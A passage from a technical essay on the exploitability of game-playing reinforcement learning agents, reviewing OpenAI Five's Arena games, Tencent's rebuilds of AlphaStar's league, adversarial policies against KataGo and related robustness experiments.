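OpenAI ran something closer to that experiment in April 2019 with OpenAI Five, its agent for Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. OpenAI Five had just beaten the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none, with bothteams limited to 17 of the game's 117 characters. It had trained by playing its current self in 80 per cent of games and older versions in the other 20 per cent, with no exploiters.

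For four days, in an event called Arena, anyone could play OpenAI Five at Dota 2 as often as they liked, knowing it was an AI. OpenAI (2019) announced the event as a test of how far people could exploit the agent or otherwise beat it reliably. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games and that OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, 42 times in all.

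OpenAI counted a game as a win if the human team abandoned it, and 3,140 of the 7,215 wins were of this kind. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0 per cent.

The losses were not spread evenly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), a single team was responsible for ten of them. By OpenAI's totals, the other 28 winning teams shared 32 victories, so at least 24 of them won only once. (Engadget also credits three other teams with three wins in a row, but that would bring the 28 teams' total to at least 34.)

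ONE Esports reports that the ten wins came in a row and describes how the team did it:

- It avoided large fights and attacked buildings along one of the map's three lanes instead.
- It intercepted the small computer-controlled soldiers, or creeps, that marched towards its base. Buildings are much harder to destroy when an attacker arrives without creeps, so OpenAI Five could not break through.
- It used invisibility to attack buildings and escape, which OpenAI Five handled badly.
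- It bought items that do extra damage to buildings and quickly destroyed the Ancient once it was exposed.

Luck is a poor explanation for one team's ten straight wins against OpenAI Five. A team that won half its games would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, and nearly every other team won far less than half. Yet the streak barely affected OpenAI Five's overall win rate, which rises from 99.4 to 99.6 per cent if those ten games are left out.

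Self-play could also explain why the strategy worked. Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, and that early in training it fell far behind when opponents avoided them. The final agent was better at holding back when it was losing, but it had practiced only against versions of itself, which tended to fight about as much as it did. An exploiter might have learned to avoid fights, though nobody tested this. Some of the weaknesses had another cause. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that the parts of the system that programmers had scripted by hand would stay weak however long it trained, but that it could learn to handle invisibility.

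Arena also gave OpenAI some grounds for confidence. In GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Brockman says players worked together to catalogue weaknesses but found none of the easy exploits that defeat hand-programmed bots. The first human win came only after 459 games, and the winners were mostly very highly ranked. But the average team played just over two games, so most teams had little time to learn anything.

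OG's players expected practice to help them win. Irpan (2019) quotes an interview in which their captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, said after the defeat that his team would surely win a game if it played five. He thought it would start winning very reliably if it played 50.

He had a precedent in an earlier OpenAI agent that played the one-against-one version of Dota 2. In 2017, it beat two top professionals, Arteezy 10–0 and Sumail 6–0, and Sumail called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let people at a tournament play more than 1,000 games against it, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists three kinds of exploit that worked. In one, the player got creeps to chase them around the map until the agent's undefended tower fell. In another, the player used a pair of items to gain speed and score an early kill. Only the third, landing several difficult attacks in the opening moments, needed much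 skill.

These results don't apply directly to AlphaStar, which trained with exploiters. But they show that a system can beat the best players in the world, or win 99 per cent of its games against the public, and still lose consistently to a particular strategy.

### What a repeated-play test would have needed

To test whether people could exploit AlphaStar, DeepMind would have had to freeze one agent for each race, since changing the agent between games would have tested a mixture of agents. It would also have had to let strong players challenge each agent by name, as often as they liked, on maps the agent had trained on. The players would have needed replays to study, freedom to share what they found, and a reason, such as prize money, to keep trying after a string of losses.

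The main result would be a learning curve comparing a player's win rate in the first games with the rate after practice. Based on MMR, a player rated 300 points below AlphaStar should win about 30 per cent of games before practising. Suppose this player practises for 50 games, the number N0tail gave, and then plays 20 test games. If practice has made no difference, the player has about a 5 per cent chance of winning at least ten of the 20. If the player has found a strategy that wins 60 per cent of the time, the chance is about 87 per cent.

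With 20 such players, one would probably pass by luck, so anyone who passed should play another 20 games. A second player could then try the same strategy from a written description. If it worked for both, the wins would be due to a weakness in AlphaStar rather than one player's unusual talent.

At ten minutes a game, the practice and both sets of test games would take each player about 15 hours. The agent would need little hardware, since each agent that played on Battle.net ran on a single consumer graphics card.

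## What happened when other teams rebuilt the league?

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent have rebuilt AlphaStar's league at least twice, each time with far less hardware than DeepMind had. *TStarBot-X* describes the first attempt, from 2020. Its agent played only Zerg against Zerg on a single map and trained on 144 graphics cards. The league played new game steps at 1/73 of the speed of AlphaStar's and learned from steps at 1/30 of the speed. The two ratios differ because Tencent's team reused each step about five times, while DeepMind reused each step twice. AlphaStar trained three races, so the speeds for a single race were closer to 1/24 and 1/10 of AlphaStar's.

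### A league that settled on two attacks

The team first copied AlphaStar's design as closely as it could, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, a rush with small, fast Zerglings or a push with sturdier Roaches. The other agents in the league also used few types of units. The agents still kept getting stronger, so a rising rating would not have revealed this lack of variety.

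The Tencent team suspected that there was too little exploration. A main exploiter's run took up to a day at DeepMind. At Tencent's speed it would have taken more than ten days, so very few exploiters would have entered the league. Shorter runs did not work either, because exploiters that kept restarting could hardly catch up with a main agent that never restarted, and they fell further behind as training went on. Using only one race also left fewer new strategies to discover.

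Most exploiters probably learn the same early attacks because they start from the same network and train only briefly. As a result, the matchmaker has many snapshots to choose from, but they cover few strategies.

### Different starting points and longer lives

The team's first remedy was to start exploiters from different networks. It made six copies of its human-imitating network and trained each further on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy. One copy specialised in flying units called Mutalisks, for example, and another in attacking with the workers that normally gather resources. A "specific exploiter" starts from one of these copies and trains against the main agent. It has a larger penalty than other agents for departing from its starting policy, so it spends its limited time getting better at one strategy.

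The second remedy was to let new exploiters continue from earlier ones. In the simplest version, each new exploiter starts from the predecessor that does best against the main agent. In trials, this could add several strong exploiters with similar strategies in quick succession, which disrupted the main agent's training. The team therefore preferred an adaptive version, in which a new exploiter continues from a predecessor only if that predecessor wins 20 to 50 per cent of its games against the current main agent and no other exploiter has already continued from it. If several predecessors qualify, the new exploiter continues from the one closest to 50 per cent. If none do, it starts over.

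Suppose the first exploiter wins 35 per cent of its games. The second continues from it and reaches 60 per cent, which is above the limit, so the third starts over and reaches 40 per cent. Meanwhile, the main agent has practised against the second exploiter and cut that exploiter's win rate to 48 per cent, so the fourth continues from the second. A strategy therefore gets more training once the main agent has begun to cope with it, and until then the exploiter searches for a different strategy.

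The full league had one main agent and eight adaptive exploiters, six of which used the specialised starting points and two the general one. The matchmaking changed much less. The main agent played itself in 25 per cent of games, ordinary PFSP opponents in 60 per cent and forgotten opponents in 15 per cent.

### Did more varied exploiters help?

The team compared this league with its copy of AlphaStar's league in runs of one week each, using relative population performance (RPP). The new league as a whole did only slightly better than the copy, but its main agents clearly outperformed the copy's main agents. The comparison between main agents is better evidence because it leaves out the exploiters.

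Both leagues used 64 graphics cards for their exploiters, but the copy divided them among four exploiters and the new league among eight. Each exploiter in the new league had half as much computing power, yet the league produced a better main agent. At this scale, variety among exploiters seems to have mattered more than the strength of each one.

Two further changes did not affect which opponents the agent played. Hand-written rules, such as preparing for air attacks after seeing an enemy air unit, helped a little. Penalizing the agent for differing too much from a snapshot of itself taken about 12 hours earlier helped much more. Some of the final agent's strength therefore came from learning faster, regardless of its opponents.

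The final run lasted 57 days and produced 583 players. On the last day, the main agent won more than half its games against nearly all of them, but a few recent exploiters beat it. Vinyals and colleagues took the decline of AlphaStar's main exploiters as a sign of robustness, but *TStarBot-X* suggests that DeepMind could have used its computing power better elsewhere.

Four expert players then tested the agent:

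| Player's rank | Usual race | Agent's wins | Agent's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | Protoss | 11 | 0 |
| Master | Protoss and Terran | 13 | 0 |
| Grandmaster | Zerg | 7 | 0 |
| Grandmaster | Zerg and Protoss | 4 | 1 |

These results show that the agent was strong, though everyone had to play Zerg, which was neither Master's usual race. The agent also did not have to move a camera, unlike the final AlphaStar. Nobody played it more than 13 times, and in half its games it followed a randomly chosen human strategy, which made it harder to study. The Grandmaster who won a game against it said it was bad at multitasking and at dealing with an opponent who multitasks. A forum user had made a similar complaint about AlphaStar.

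### Giving exploiters goals

Tencent's next system, ROA-Star (Huang et al., 2023), played Protoss against Protoss and trained for 50 days. Each agent learned from about 11,000 steps per second, roughly a fifth of AlphaStar's rate. ROA-Star kept the mix of agents that AlphaStar used for a single race, but gave most exploiters a particular strategy to follow.

They collected 193 strategies from human games, using the same kind of summary, z, as AlphaStar. For each z, they tracked how often the main agent won when told to follow it, and how far its actual build order strayed from the plan. Whenever an exploiter restarted, it took one of three forms:

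- In 30 per cent of restarts, it began as a copy of the current main agent and followed one of the strategies that agent won with most often. It could then spend its whole run perfecting its control of units and might expose mistakes in the main agent's.
- In 50 per cent, it began from the human-imitating network and followed a strategy that the main agent carried out badly. This was meant to expose strategies the main agent had hardly explored.
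- In 20 per cent, it had no assigned strategy, like AlphaStar's exploiters.

Huang and colleagues found that they needed a new reward to teach an agent an unfamiliar strategy. AlphaStar's reward measured the overall similarity between two build orders, so an agent could earn most of it by building the common units and leaving out the crucial ones. The new method rewarded only the items before the first mistake and trained the network directly towards the item it had missed. On six unfamiliar build orders, agents trained with AlphaStar's reward never learned to build the last item. Agents trained with the new method built it 50 to 80 per cent of the time when they had built everything before it correctly.

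### Seeing an attack coming

A main agent may be able to stop an attack and still lose because it detects the attack too late. Huang and colleagues say that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively. They cite ladder replays, not all from the final version, in which Grandmasters beat it with a cannon rush. DeepMind's lenient test against held-out strategies had included a cannon rush.

ROA-Star's agents therefore have an extra network, trained on human games, that guesses what the opponent is hiding. It predicts the opponent's units, the technologies under research and the location of important buildings. The agent receives a summary of these predictions and earns a reward for scouting that improves them. The prediction error at time t is

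H(t) = −Σ_i y_i ln P_i

where y_i is 1 if answer i is true and 0 otherwise, and P_i is the probability the network gives it. The scouting reward is the drop from H(t) to its lowest value in the next 30 seconds.

Suppose the opponent has secretly built a Dark Shrine, which lets them train invisible attackers. If a scout finds it and the probability the network assigns to it rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the error falls by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and the agent earns that much reward. The agent receives no penalty when the error rises, because the opponent's strategy becomes harder to predict as the game goes on.

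To separate the effects of these changes, Huang and colleagues trained several versions for five days each. They then played 100 games between every pair of main agents and recorded each final agent's lowest win rate:

| Training method | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar's method | 6% |
| With exploiters following random human strategies | 12% |
| With opponent prediction and scouting | 19% |
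| With goals chosen for the exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with both chosen goals and prediction | 50% |

Goals chosen from the main agent's record helped more than random ones. Chosen goals alone added 15 percentage points and prediction alone added 13, but together they added 44. This may be because an exploiter can expose the main agent to a hidden attack, but the main agent can learn the right response only if it can tell when that attack is coming. These are single training runs, so the exact differences could change if the team repeated them.

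The team also tested prediction against four fixed strategies. Prediction raised the main agent's win rate from 22 to 52 per cent against a strategy based on Stalkers, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against the other three.

In a ten-day comparison, the main agent from the AlphaStar copy won an average of 70 per cent of its games against all the players from both leagues, but this average hid a win rate of only 1 per cent against the opponent it did worst against. ROA-Star's main agent won 84 per cent on average and 44 per cent against its own most difficult opponent. The copy had only about 5 per cent as many training steps as DeepMind's main agents, so this result is better evidence about AlphaStar's method with limited training than about the agent that reached Grandmaster.

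Even ROA-Star's exploiters seem to have reached their step limit in nearly every run. The main exploiter had to restart after at most 400 million steps. If it trained as fast as the main agent, restarting only at the limit would have produced about 110 snapshots in 50 days, and it saved 113. The two league exploiters saved 216 and 218, when restarting only at their limit would have produced 221. An exploiter that misses its 70 per cent target can still be useful practice, but better goals did not make weaknesses quick to find.

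### Sixty games against professionals

Huang and colleagues also ran the kind of repeated-play test that AlphaStar never had. Three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, each played ROA-Star 20 times, with ten games in one session and ten more a week later. They could study replays between games and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. Two of them chose a fee that paid three times as much for a win as for a loss.

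ROA-Star drew 10–10 with Jieshi and MacSed and beat Cyan 12–8. It also won three of five games against herO, the second-ranked Protoss player.

The team concluded that the professionals had not found a strategy that consistently beat ROA-Star. But ROA-Star's win rate fell as the players learned more about it. It won most of its first five games against both Jieshi and MacSed, so it can have won at most 7 of the last 15 against each. Some of the decline may be luck, but the players may also have still been improving when the test ended.

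### Learning from the main agent's own estimates

An exploiter that learns only from wins and losses has to finish a game before it gets any feedback. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, found a way to give it feedback after every move. The main agent it trains against is frozen and has a network that estimates how much reward each possible action will bring. A move that lowers the main agent's best estimate is probably good for the exploiter, so they used this reward:

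exploiter's reward = game reward − αγ max_a Q(s′, a)

Here Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate for action a in the position s′ that follows the exploiter's move. The discount γ is slightly below 1, and α sets the estimate's weight. The extra term disappears when the game ends. The team also shifted this term so that it was never positive, because otherwise an exploiter could collect rewards by prolonging a good position instead of winning.

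In the team's largest experiment, for example, the reward for a win was 10 and α was 0.01. If a move lowered the main agent's best estimate from +5 to −5, the exploiter's reward would rise by about 0.1. This is small compared with the reward for winning, but the exploiter receives it immediately.

The weight has to be small because the estimates can be wrong, which is a particular problem when searching for weaknesses. If the main agent has a blind spot, its network may assign a high value to a position just before the agent loses, so the extra reward can steer the exploiter away from the moves that would win.

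Bairamian and colleagues tested poor estimates in Connect 4 by using an opponent that looked only three moves ahead. A learner that relied entirely on this opponent's evaluations ended with an average score of about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. One that gave the evaluations a weight of 0.01 learned much faster than one that used only the game's result.

The largest experiment used Ubisoft's sword-fighting game *For Honor*. The league trained without human data or league exploiters, on two GPUs and one machine that ran the games. An exploiter counted as successful only if it beat the frozen main agent in 85 per cent of duels, so each success represented a serious weakness. In 24 hours, the Minimax method produced 11 successful exploiters in each of three runs. Adding rewards for landing or avoiding hits produced at most nine per run, and rewarding only wins did worse. In a separate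 100-hour run, the Minimax method produced 16 and the win-only reward 13, so new weaknesses evidently became much harder to find after the first day.

The main agent from the best Minimax run then beat the main agents from the other three leagues in 66 to 80 per cent of duels. None of these opponents had been trained against it, so the result shows that it was stronger but not necessarily more robust. The method is unnecessary when a simple reward already gives good feedback. In the Atari game Boxing, a point for every punch landed worked better.

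### Lessons from football and drone racing

*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used a league to train teams for simulated eleven-a-side football. The researchers left out league exploiters to save computing power, but late in training each new main agent or exploiter still took one or two days to reach an 80 per cent win rate.

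The team found that an agent's style depended heavily on its starting policy and its opponents. Earlier in the project, they had included the game's built-in bot among the opponents. The bot handled the offside rule badly, so agents learned to charge forward and neglect defence, even when they were rewarded for defending. One agent that started to defend lost to the bot, and its successor went back to charging. The team removed the bot and used agents from other training runs instead. A weak opponent can therefore reduce variety if agents all learn the same trick to beat it.

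More recent work suggests that opponents other than exploiters can also provide useful variety. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained racing drones against their own snapshots and a fixed set of drones trained by other methods, some of which ignored their opponents. In about 64,000 simulated four-drone races, these drones finished more of the course than drones trained only against their own snapshots, and averaged 4.96 seconds per lap compared with 5.06.

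The test races included drones trained by the same outside methods, which gave the league-trained drones an advantage. But the league-trained drones also did better in crowded races against copies of themselves, completing 56 per cent of the course on average with eight drones in the race, twice as many as in training. This is evidence that outside opponents help an agent cope with unfamiliar situations. It is weaker evidence about exploitation, because the other drones were trying to win the race, not to find a particular drone's weaknesses.

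*Learning to Contest* (2026) measures exploitability more directly, in a much smaller problem where agents share a resource and a selfish one may take too much. Agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters had exploitability of 1.20 to 1.51, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 for agents trained against one fixed adversary and 6 for agents with no protection. The fixed adversary always claimed the resource, so agents trained against it never learned when to resist.

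A main agent can also learn from an exploiter without waiting for a snapshot. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains the two together. The main agent plays its current estimate of an equilibrium strategy, and the exploiter plays its estimated best response. This shortens the delay between finding a weakness and practising against it, but the exploiter still has to find the weakness first.

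### How many searches does it take?

PFSP can choose only among strategies that an agent in the league plays, so what matchmaking can fix depends on which strategies the exploiters find. A rough calculation shows how computing power and variety affect their search.

Suppose one exploiter run has a 2 per cent chance of finding a certain weakness. If AlphaStar's exploiters usually ran until their time limits, each race had about 88 fresh starts in 44 days. The chance that at least one finds the weakness is 1 − 0.98^88, or 83 per cent. If a smaller budget shortens every run and cuts each run's chance to 0.2 per cent, the chance that at least one of 88 starts finds the weakness falls to 16 per cent.

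A team with the smaller budget could instead assign 11 of the 88 runs to the right strategy from the start. If this raises each run's chance to 10 per cent, the league finds the weakness 69 per cent of the time. These probabilities are invented, but they show how Tencent's goals and specialised starting points could make up for some of the missing hardware. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Exploiters that start from the same network and learn the same rush repeat one another's searches, so 88 runs may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

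Assigned strategies help only if the list includes the right one. Tencent took its lists from human games, with six strategies for the first system and 193 for ROA-Star. A strategy that people never use could therefore emerge in the league only by chance.

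## Can a newly trained adversary still beat these agents?

A league's exploiters shape the agents they attack, so they can't serve as an independent test of those agents. An independent test requires a researcher to freeze the agent after training and train a new opponent solely to beat it.

Freezing an agent makes it easier to search for an adversary that beats it. As *Approximate exploitability* explains, an agent that never changes is part of the adversary's environment, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can look for a best response. If the trained adversary wins 70 per cent of games, a best response would win at least 70 per cent and perhaps all of them, so the adversary's success is a lower bound on exploitability. In a symmetric game without draws, scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a 70 per cent win rate means exploitability is at least 0.4, out of a maximum of 1.

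### How much an adversary can miss

In very small games, a computer can calculate the exact best response, which can then be compared with the trained adversary. *Approximate exploitability* reports this comparison for Liar's Dice and Leduc, a toy version of poker. Against agents trained with a standard algorithm, the adversaries achieved 97 and 93 per cent of the possible gain.

General-purpose adversaries did less well in a much larger poker game against a scripted player that calls every bet. The adversary found only 69 per cent of the possible gain, while a method designed for poker found 99 per cent. So a general-purpose adversary can miss nearly a third of the possible gain even against a very simple opponent.

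Beating strong players is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. In Leduc poker, a player very close to the Nash equilibrium won 0.72 per game from the trained agent, but a best response would have won 2.39. An equilibrium strategy protects whoever plays it, but it doesn't change to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes.

The result also depends on the adversary's training budget and starting point. An adversary with a random start may never get a first win to learn from, as in DeepMind's chess experiment, while one that starts from human play tends to find human-like attacks, so several starting points are worth trying.

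A single win rate doesn't show how hard the weakness was to find. A chess program that loses to one obscure line of play and a program that always resigns are both completely exploitable, but the first is clearly better. *Approximate exploitability* suggests also measuring how much training an adversary needs. Plotting the adversary's win rate against its training budget would show both measures.

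### PFSP in a small fighting game

McDonald and colleagues ran this kind of test on PFSP in Footsies, a fighting game with few moves. A player loses the round when hit by a special attack, and can block only three attacks before the next one breaks their guard. Moves counter one another, so a predictable player is easy to beat.

The team compared four training methods. Two used self-play with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a bonus for keeping the agent's choices random. One kept the bonus fixed, and the other reduced it to zero during training. The third, EMAgnet, penalizes an agent for moving away from a running average of its own past networks. The fourth mixed PFSP with self-play.

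Each method trained five agents from different random seeds, for 25 million steps each. The PFSP agents had the same learning rate and shrinking bonus as the second PPO version, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of playing against snapshots in a fifth of games.

In direct matches, PFSP had a positive average return against each of the other three methods, and EMAgnet beat both versions of PPO. Every agent played 96 games against each agent from the other methods, for a total of 2,400 games per pair of methods.

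The team then froze all 20 agents and trained three adversaries against each, using PPO with the fixed bonus. The frozen agents rarely won, whichever method had trained them. EMAgnet's agents lost most often and drew least often, while PFSP's drew relatively often. After correction for multiple comparisons, PFSP and EMAgnet differed significantly in win rate (p = 0.048) and draw rate (p = 0.045). Neither method differed significantly from either version of PPO.

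PFSP therefore made agents better at beating other agents than plain self-play did, but not measurably harder to exploit. The contrast is sharper for EMAgnet, whose agents beat both kinds of PPO agent even though adversaries earned the highest returns against them. The gap in exploitability between EMAgnet and PPO could be due to chance.

The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from PFSP. Each method's fifteen adversaries attacked only five agents, three per agent. Adversaries attacking the same agent tend to get similar results, so the fifteen results are less informative than if each had come from a different agent.

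Both sides score zero if time runs out, so an agent that could always run down the clock would be impossible to exploit. McDonald and colleagues found that agents trained by all four methods became more passive as they improved, and often failed to beat an opponent that stood still. Some of PFSP's advantage over EMAgnet may come from draws it gets by stalling. This works as a defence under these rules but would be useless in a game that must have a winner.

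The adversaries probably missed some attacks as well. One of the special attacks requires a player to hold the attack button for 15 consecutive decisions and then release it while moving. Random play produces that sequence about once in 100,000 tries, and the agents almost never learned to use it. The adversaries used the same learning algorithm, so they would have had trouble finding any weakness the agents had to that attack.

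This experiment tests PFSP as a way of choosing among an agent's own past versions. It had no exploiters to add strategies the agent had never played, and the team tuned all four methods only lightly, so the results can't show what a full league would have achieved.

### A full league in Street Fighter

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested a league with exploiters in Street Fighter II. Both players controlled Ryu, and the researchers trained separate agents for the left and right sides of the screen. The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters per side, with matchmaking taken from DeepMind's pseudocode.

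They compared it with five other methods. Single-player PPO trained only against the game's built-in opponent, and the rest started from the resulting network. In independent PPO, a left-hand and a right-hand agent each learn against the other's current version, which is self-play with two networks. A two-speed version of independent PPO makes one side learn more slowly. The other two methods were FSP and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which samples past opponents in the proportions of a Nash equilibrium.

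The team picked the highest-rated agents from each method, froze them and trained PPO adversaries until they stopped improving:

| Method | Training steps, left / right | Best Elo rating, left / right | Adversary's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player PPO | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent PPO | 46M / 46M | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-speed PPO | 51M / 46M | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
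| FSP | 262M / 244M | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176M / 161M | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647M / 630M | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

Li and colleagues conclude that methods such as the league and PSRO can make agents more robust. These methods did better than single-player training, whose agent lost to adversaries 99 per cent of the time, but independent PPO did just as well. Averaged over both sides, adversaries beat the independent PPO agents in 93.5 per cent of games and the league agents in 94 per cent, although the league trained for about 14 times as many steps.

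The most likely explanation is that facing an opponent that learns made agents slightly more robust, and that the league's exploiters and matchmaking didn't detectably add to this. The results varied by up to 5 percentage points across three seeds, so they can't be used to rank the league, PSRO and the two independent methods.

A new adversary could beat the league's agents about as often as independent PPO's, even though the ratings strongly favour the league. They predict that the league's left-hand agent would beat independent PPO's right-hand agent in 95 per cent of games, and that the league's right-hand agent would beat independent PPO's left-hand agent in 92 per cent.

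The league's payoff matrix would not have revealed this vulnerability. At one stage of training, the current left-hand main agent outperformed every right-hand player in the league except the current right-hand main agent, so it had few weaknesses left by the league's standards.

These results may understate the value of the league, however. When adversaries win around nine games in ten against everyone, the final win rate barely separates good methods from bad ones. If the league's agents took ten times as much training to beat, that would be a meaningful gain in robustness, but the table would look the same. This league was also small, running on a server with eight GPUs, and used no human games to give its exploiters varied strategies.

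The agents defended sensibly when attacked, but a human player could also beat them fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, repeats the figures and the conclusion unchanged.

### More Pokémon teams, same result

An agent might be easy to exploit because it has practised in too few situations. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play competitive Pokémon with sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams. Each player brings a team of six creatures, and the best strategy depends heavily on both teams, so a larger set gives an agent more varied practice. They trained the agents using self-play, FSP and double oracle, which samples past opponents from a Nash equilibrium, but did not test PFSP or a league with exploiters.

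The range of teams used in training strongly affected ordinary results. The best one-team agent won 92 of 100 games against the best 30-team agent when they played with a team both had practised, but the 30-team agent won 67 of 100 when they played with teams neither had seen.

An adversary that started from a network that imitates human players won about 100 per cent of games against the best agent from each of the four groups after 3 million training steps. The groups therefore did not differ in measured exploitability.

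Practising with more teams could still affect robustness. All four agents may have been so exploitable that the adversary reached its ceiling well before 3 million steps. The definition of exploitability also penalizes agents that play many teams, because it takes the adversary's best result over all pairings of teams. An agent that plays 30 teams faces 900 pairings when its opponent uses the same set, and one bad pairing is enough to give it a high exploitability score. Comparing how many steps the adversary needed to win half its games would have been more informative.

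One of the four agents had a serious weakness that was clear even without a new adversary. The top-rated one-team agent, which learned first from human games and then by FSP, won matches against a player who had qualified for the World Championships. But it lost 83 of 100 games to an agent that used FSP without human data and was rated 51 points lower. The agent without human data lost 62 of 100 games to the double-oracle agent, which lost 83 of 100 to the top-rated agent.

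Angliss and colleagues report that strong human players could adapt to the top-rated agent and beat it after playing it enough times in a row.

### Superhuman Go programs

The agents in these experiments may have been exploitable simply because they weren't very good. That explanation wouldn't apply to KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play without a league. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". It is already superhuman at about 64 visits per move.

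Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, starting from randomly initialized networks. Each adversary first played an early version of KataGo, moved to later versions as its win rate rose, and then played the final version with more and more search. It could also query KataGo's network to predict replies, which an ordinary opponent could not do.

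Training the first adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while a few stray stones still kept KataGo from scoring its territory. Human players would normally remove such stones before counting, so these wins depended on the scoring rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

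Another adversary, trained against the patched KataGo, found a real weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture. The adversary won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, a search that can take over an hour. Training the adversary used about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo.

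The same adversary loses to human amateurs. A rating based on a wide pool of players would put it far below KataGo, so a matchmaker that selects strong opponents would be unlikely to select it.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness before the adversary found it. A Go expert on the team then learned the attack from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. If three years of public use did not expose a weakness that people can exploit by hand, AlphaStar's 90 ladder games against people could easily have failed to expose one too.

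### Defences that stopped only the old attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon almost stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo and against two defences of their own:

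| Program under attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, different attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
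| New program built on a transformer, ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The different attack in the second row causes KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Its adversary was trained from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring attack, so it was freer to find another attack. Adversaries trained from the finished ring-attack adversary kept producing new versions of the ring attack.

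The transformer program was a test of whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but the ring attack still worked. Self-play training is therefore a likely cause, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

The nine-round defence comes closest to AlphaStar's league. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest frozen adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary then trained against the updated KataGo, much as a main exploiter would. Unlike AlphaStar's main exploiters, each adversary continued training from the previous one instead of starting over. All of the adversaries used some form of the ring attack.

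By the end, KataGo needed only a modest amount of search to beat all the adversaries it had trained against. So it had forgotten almost none of its defences, and forgetting is the problem that PFSP is best at fixing. But it lacked a general defence. The ninth adversary changed the shape of the stones inside the ring, which hardly matters to a human player, and still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

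An adversary can fail against an agent that another adversary could beat. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, but the ninth adversary beat those same versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training and that KataGo had not been any more robust in those rounds. The decline of AlphaStar's main exploiters could have the same explanation.

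The defences made the program harder to attack. The separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits after using less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing power. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4 per cent and had stopped improving. An evaluator who tested only this adversary at 4,096 visits would have declared the program nearly safe, although the ninth adversary could beat it at that setting.

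Finding new attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend finding ways to train a variety of adversaries with less computing power. They also suggest training a population of strategies. Wang and colleagues name AlphaStar's league as one such method that might be more robust than self-play, but neither team trained a Go program that way.

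## Are there better ways to choose opponents?

PFSP's f_hard weighting favors opponents that beat the agent being trained. In 2019, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, training each agent against players it already beats or ties. Since then, other researchers have reached superhuman play in complex games without keeping a league.

### Adding one best response at a time

The 2019 proposal modifies policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017 that builds a population in rounds. Each round has three steps:

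1. Play all the agents against one another to fill in the payoff matrix.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the matrix, which gives each agent a share of a mixture.
3. Train a new agent to beat that mixture, and add it to the population.

The "oracle" is the learning algorithm that carries out the third step. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population starts with only rock, the mixture is all rock, so the new agent learns paper. Paper beats rock, so the next mixture is all paper and the next agent learns scissors. The mixture is then split evenly among the three, no strategy beats it, and PSRO is finished. In a transitive game, one agent always beats the rest and gets all the weight in the mixture, so PSRO becomes self-play.

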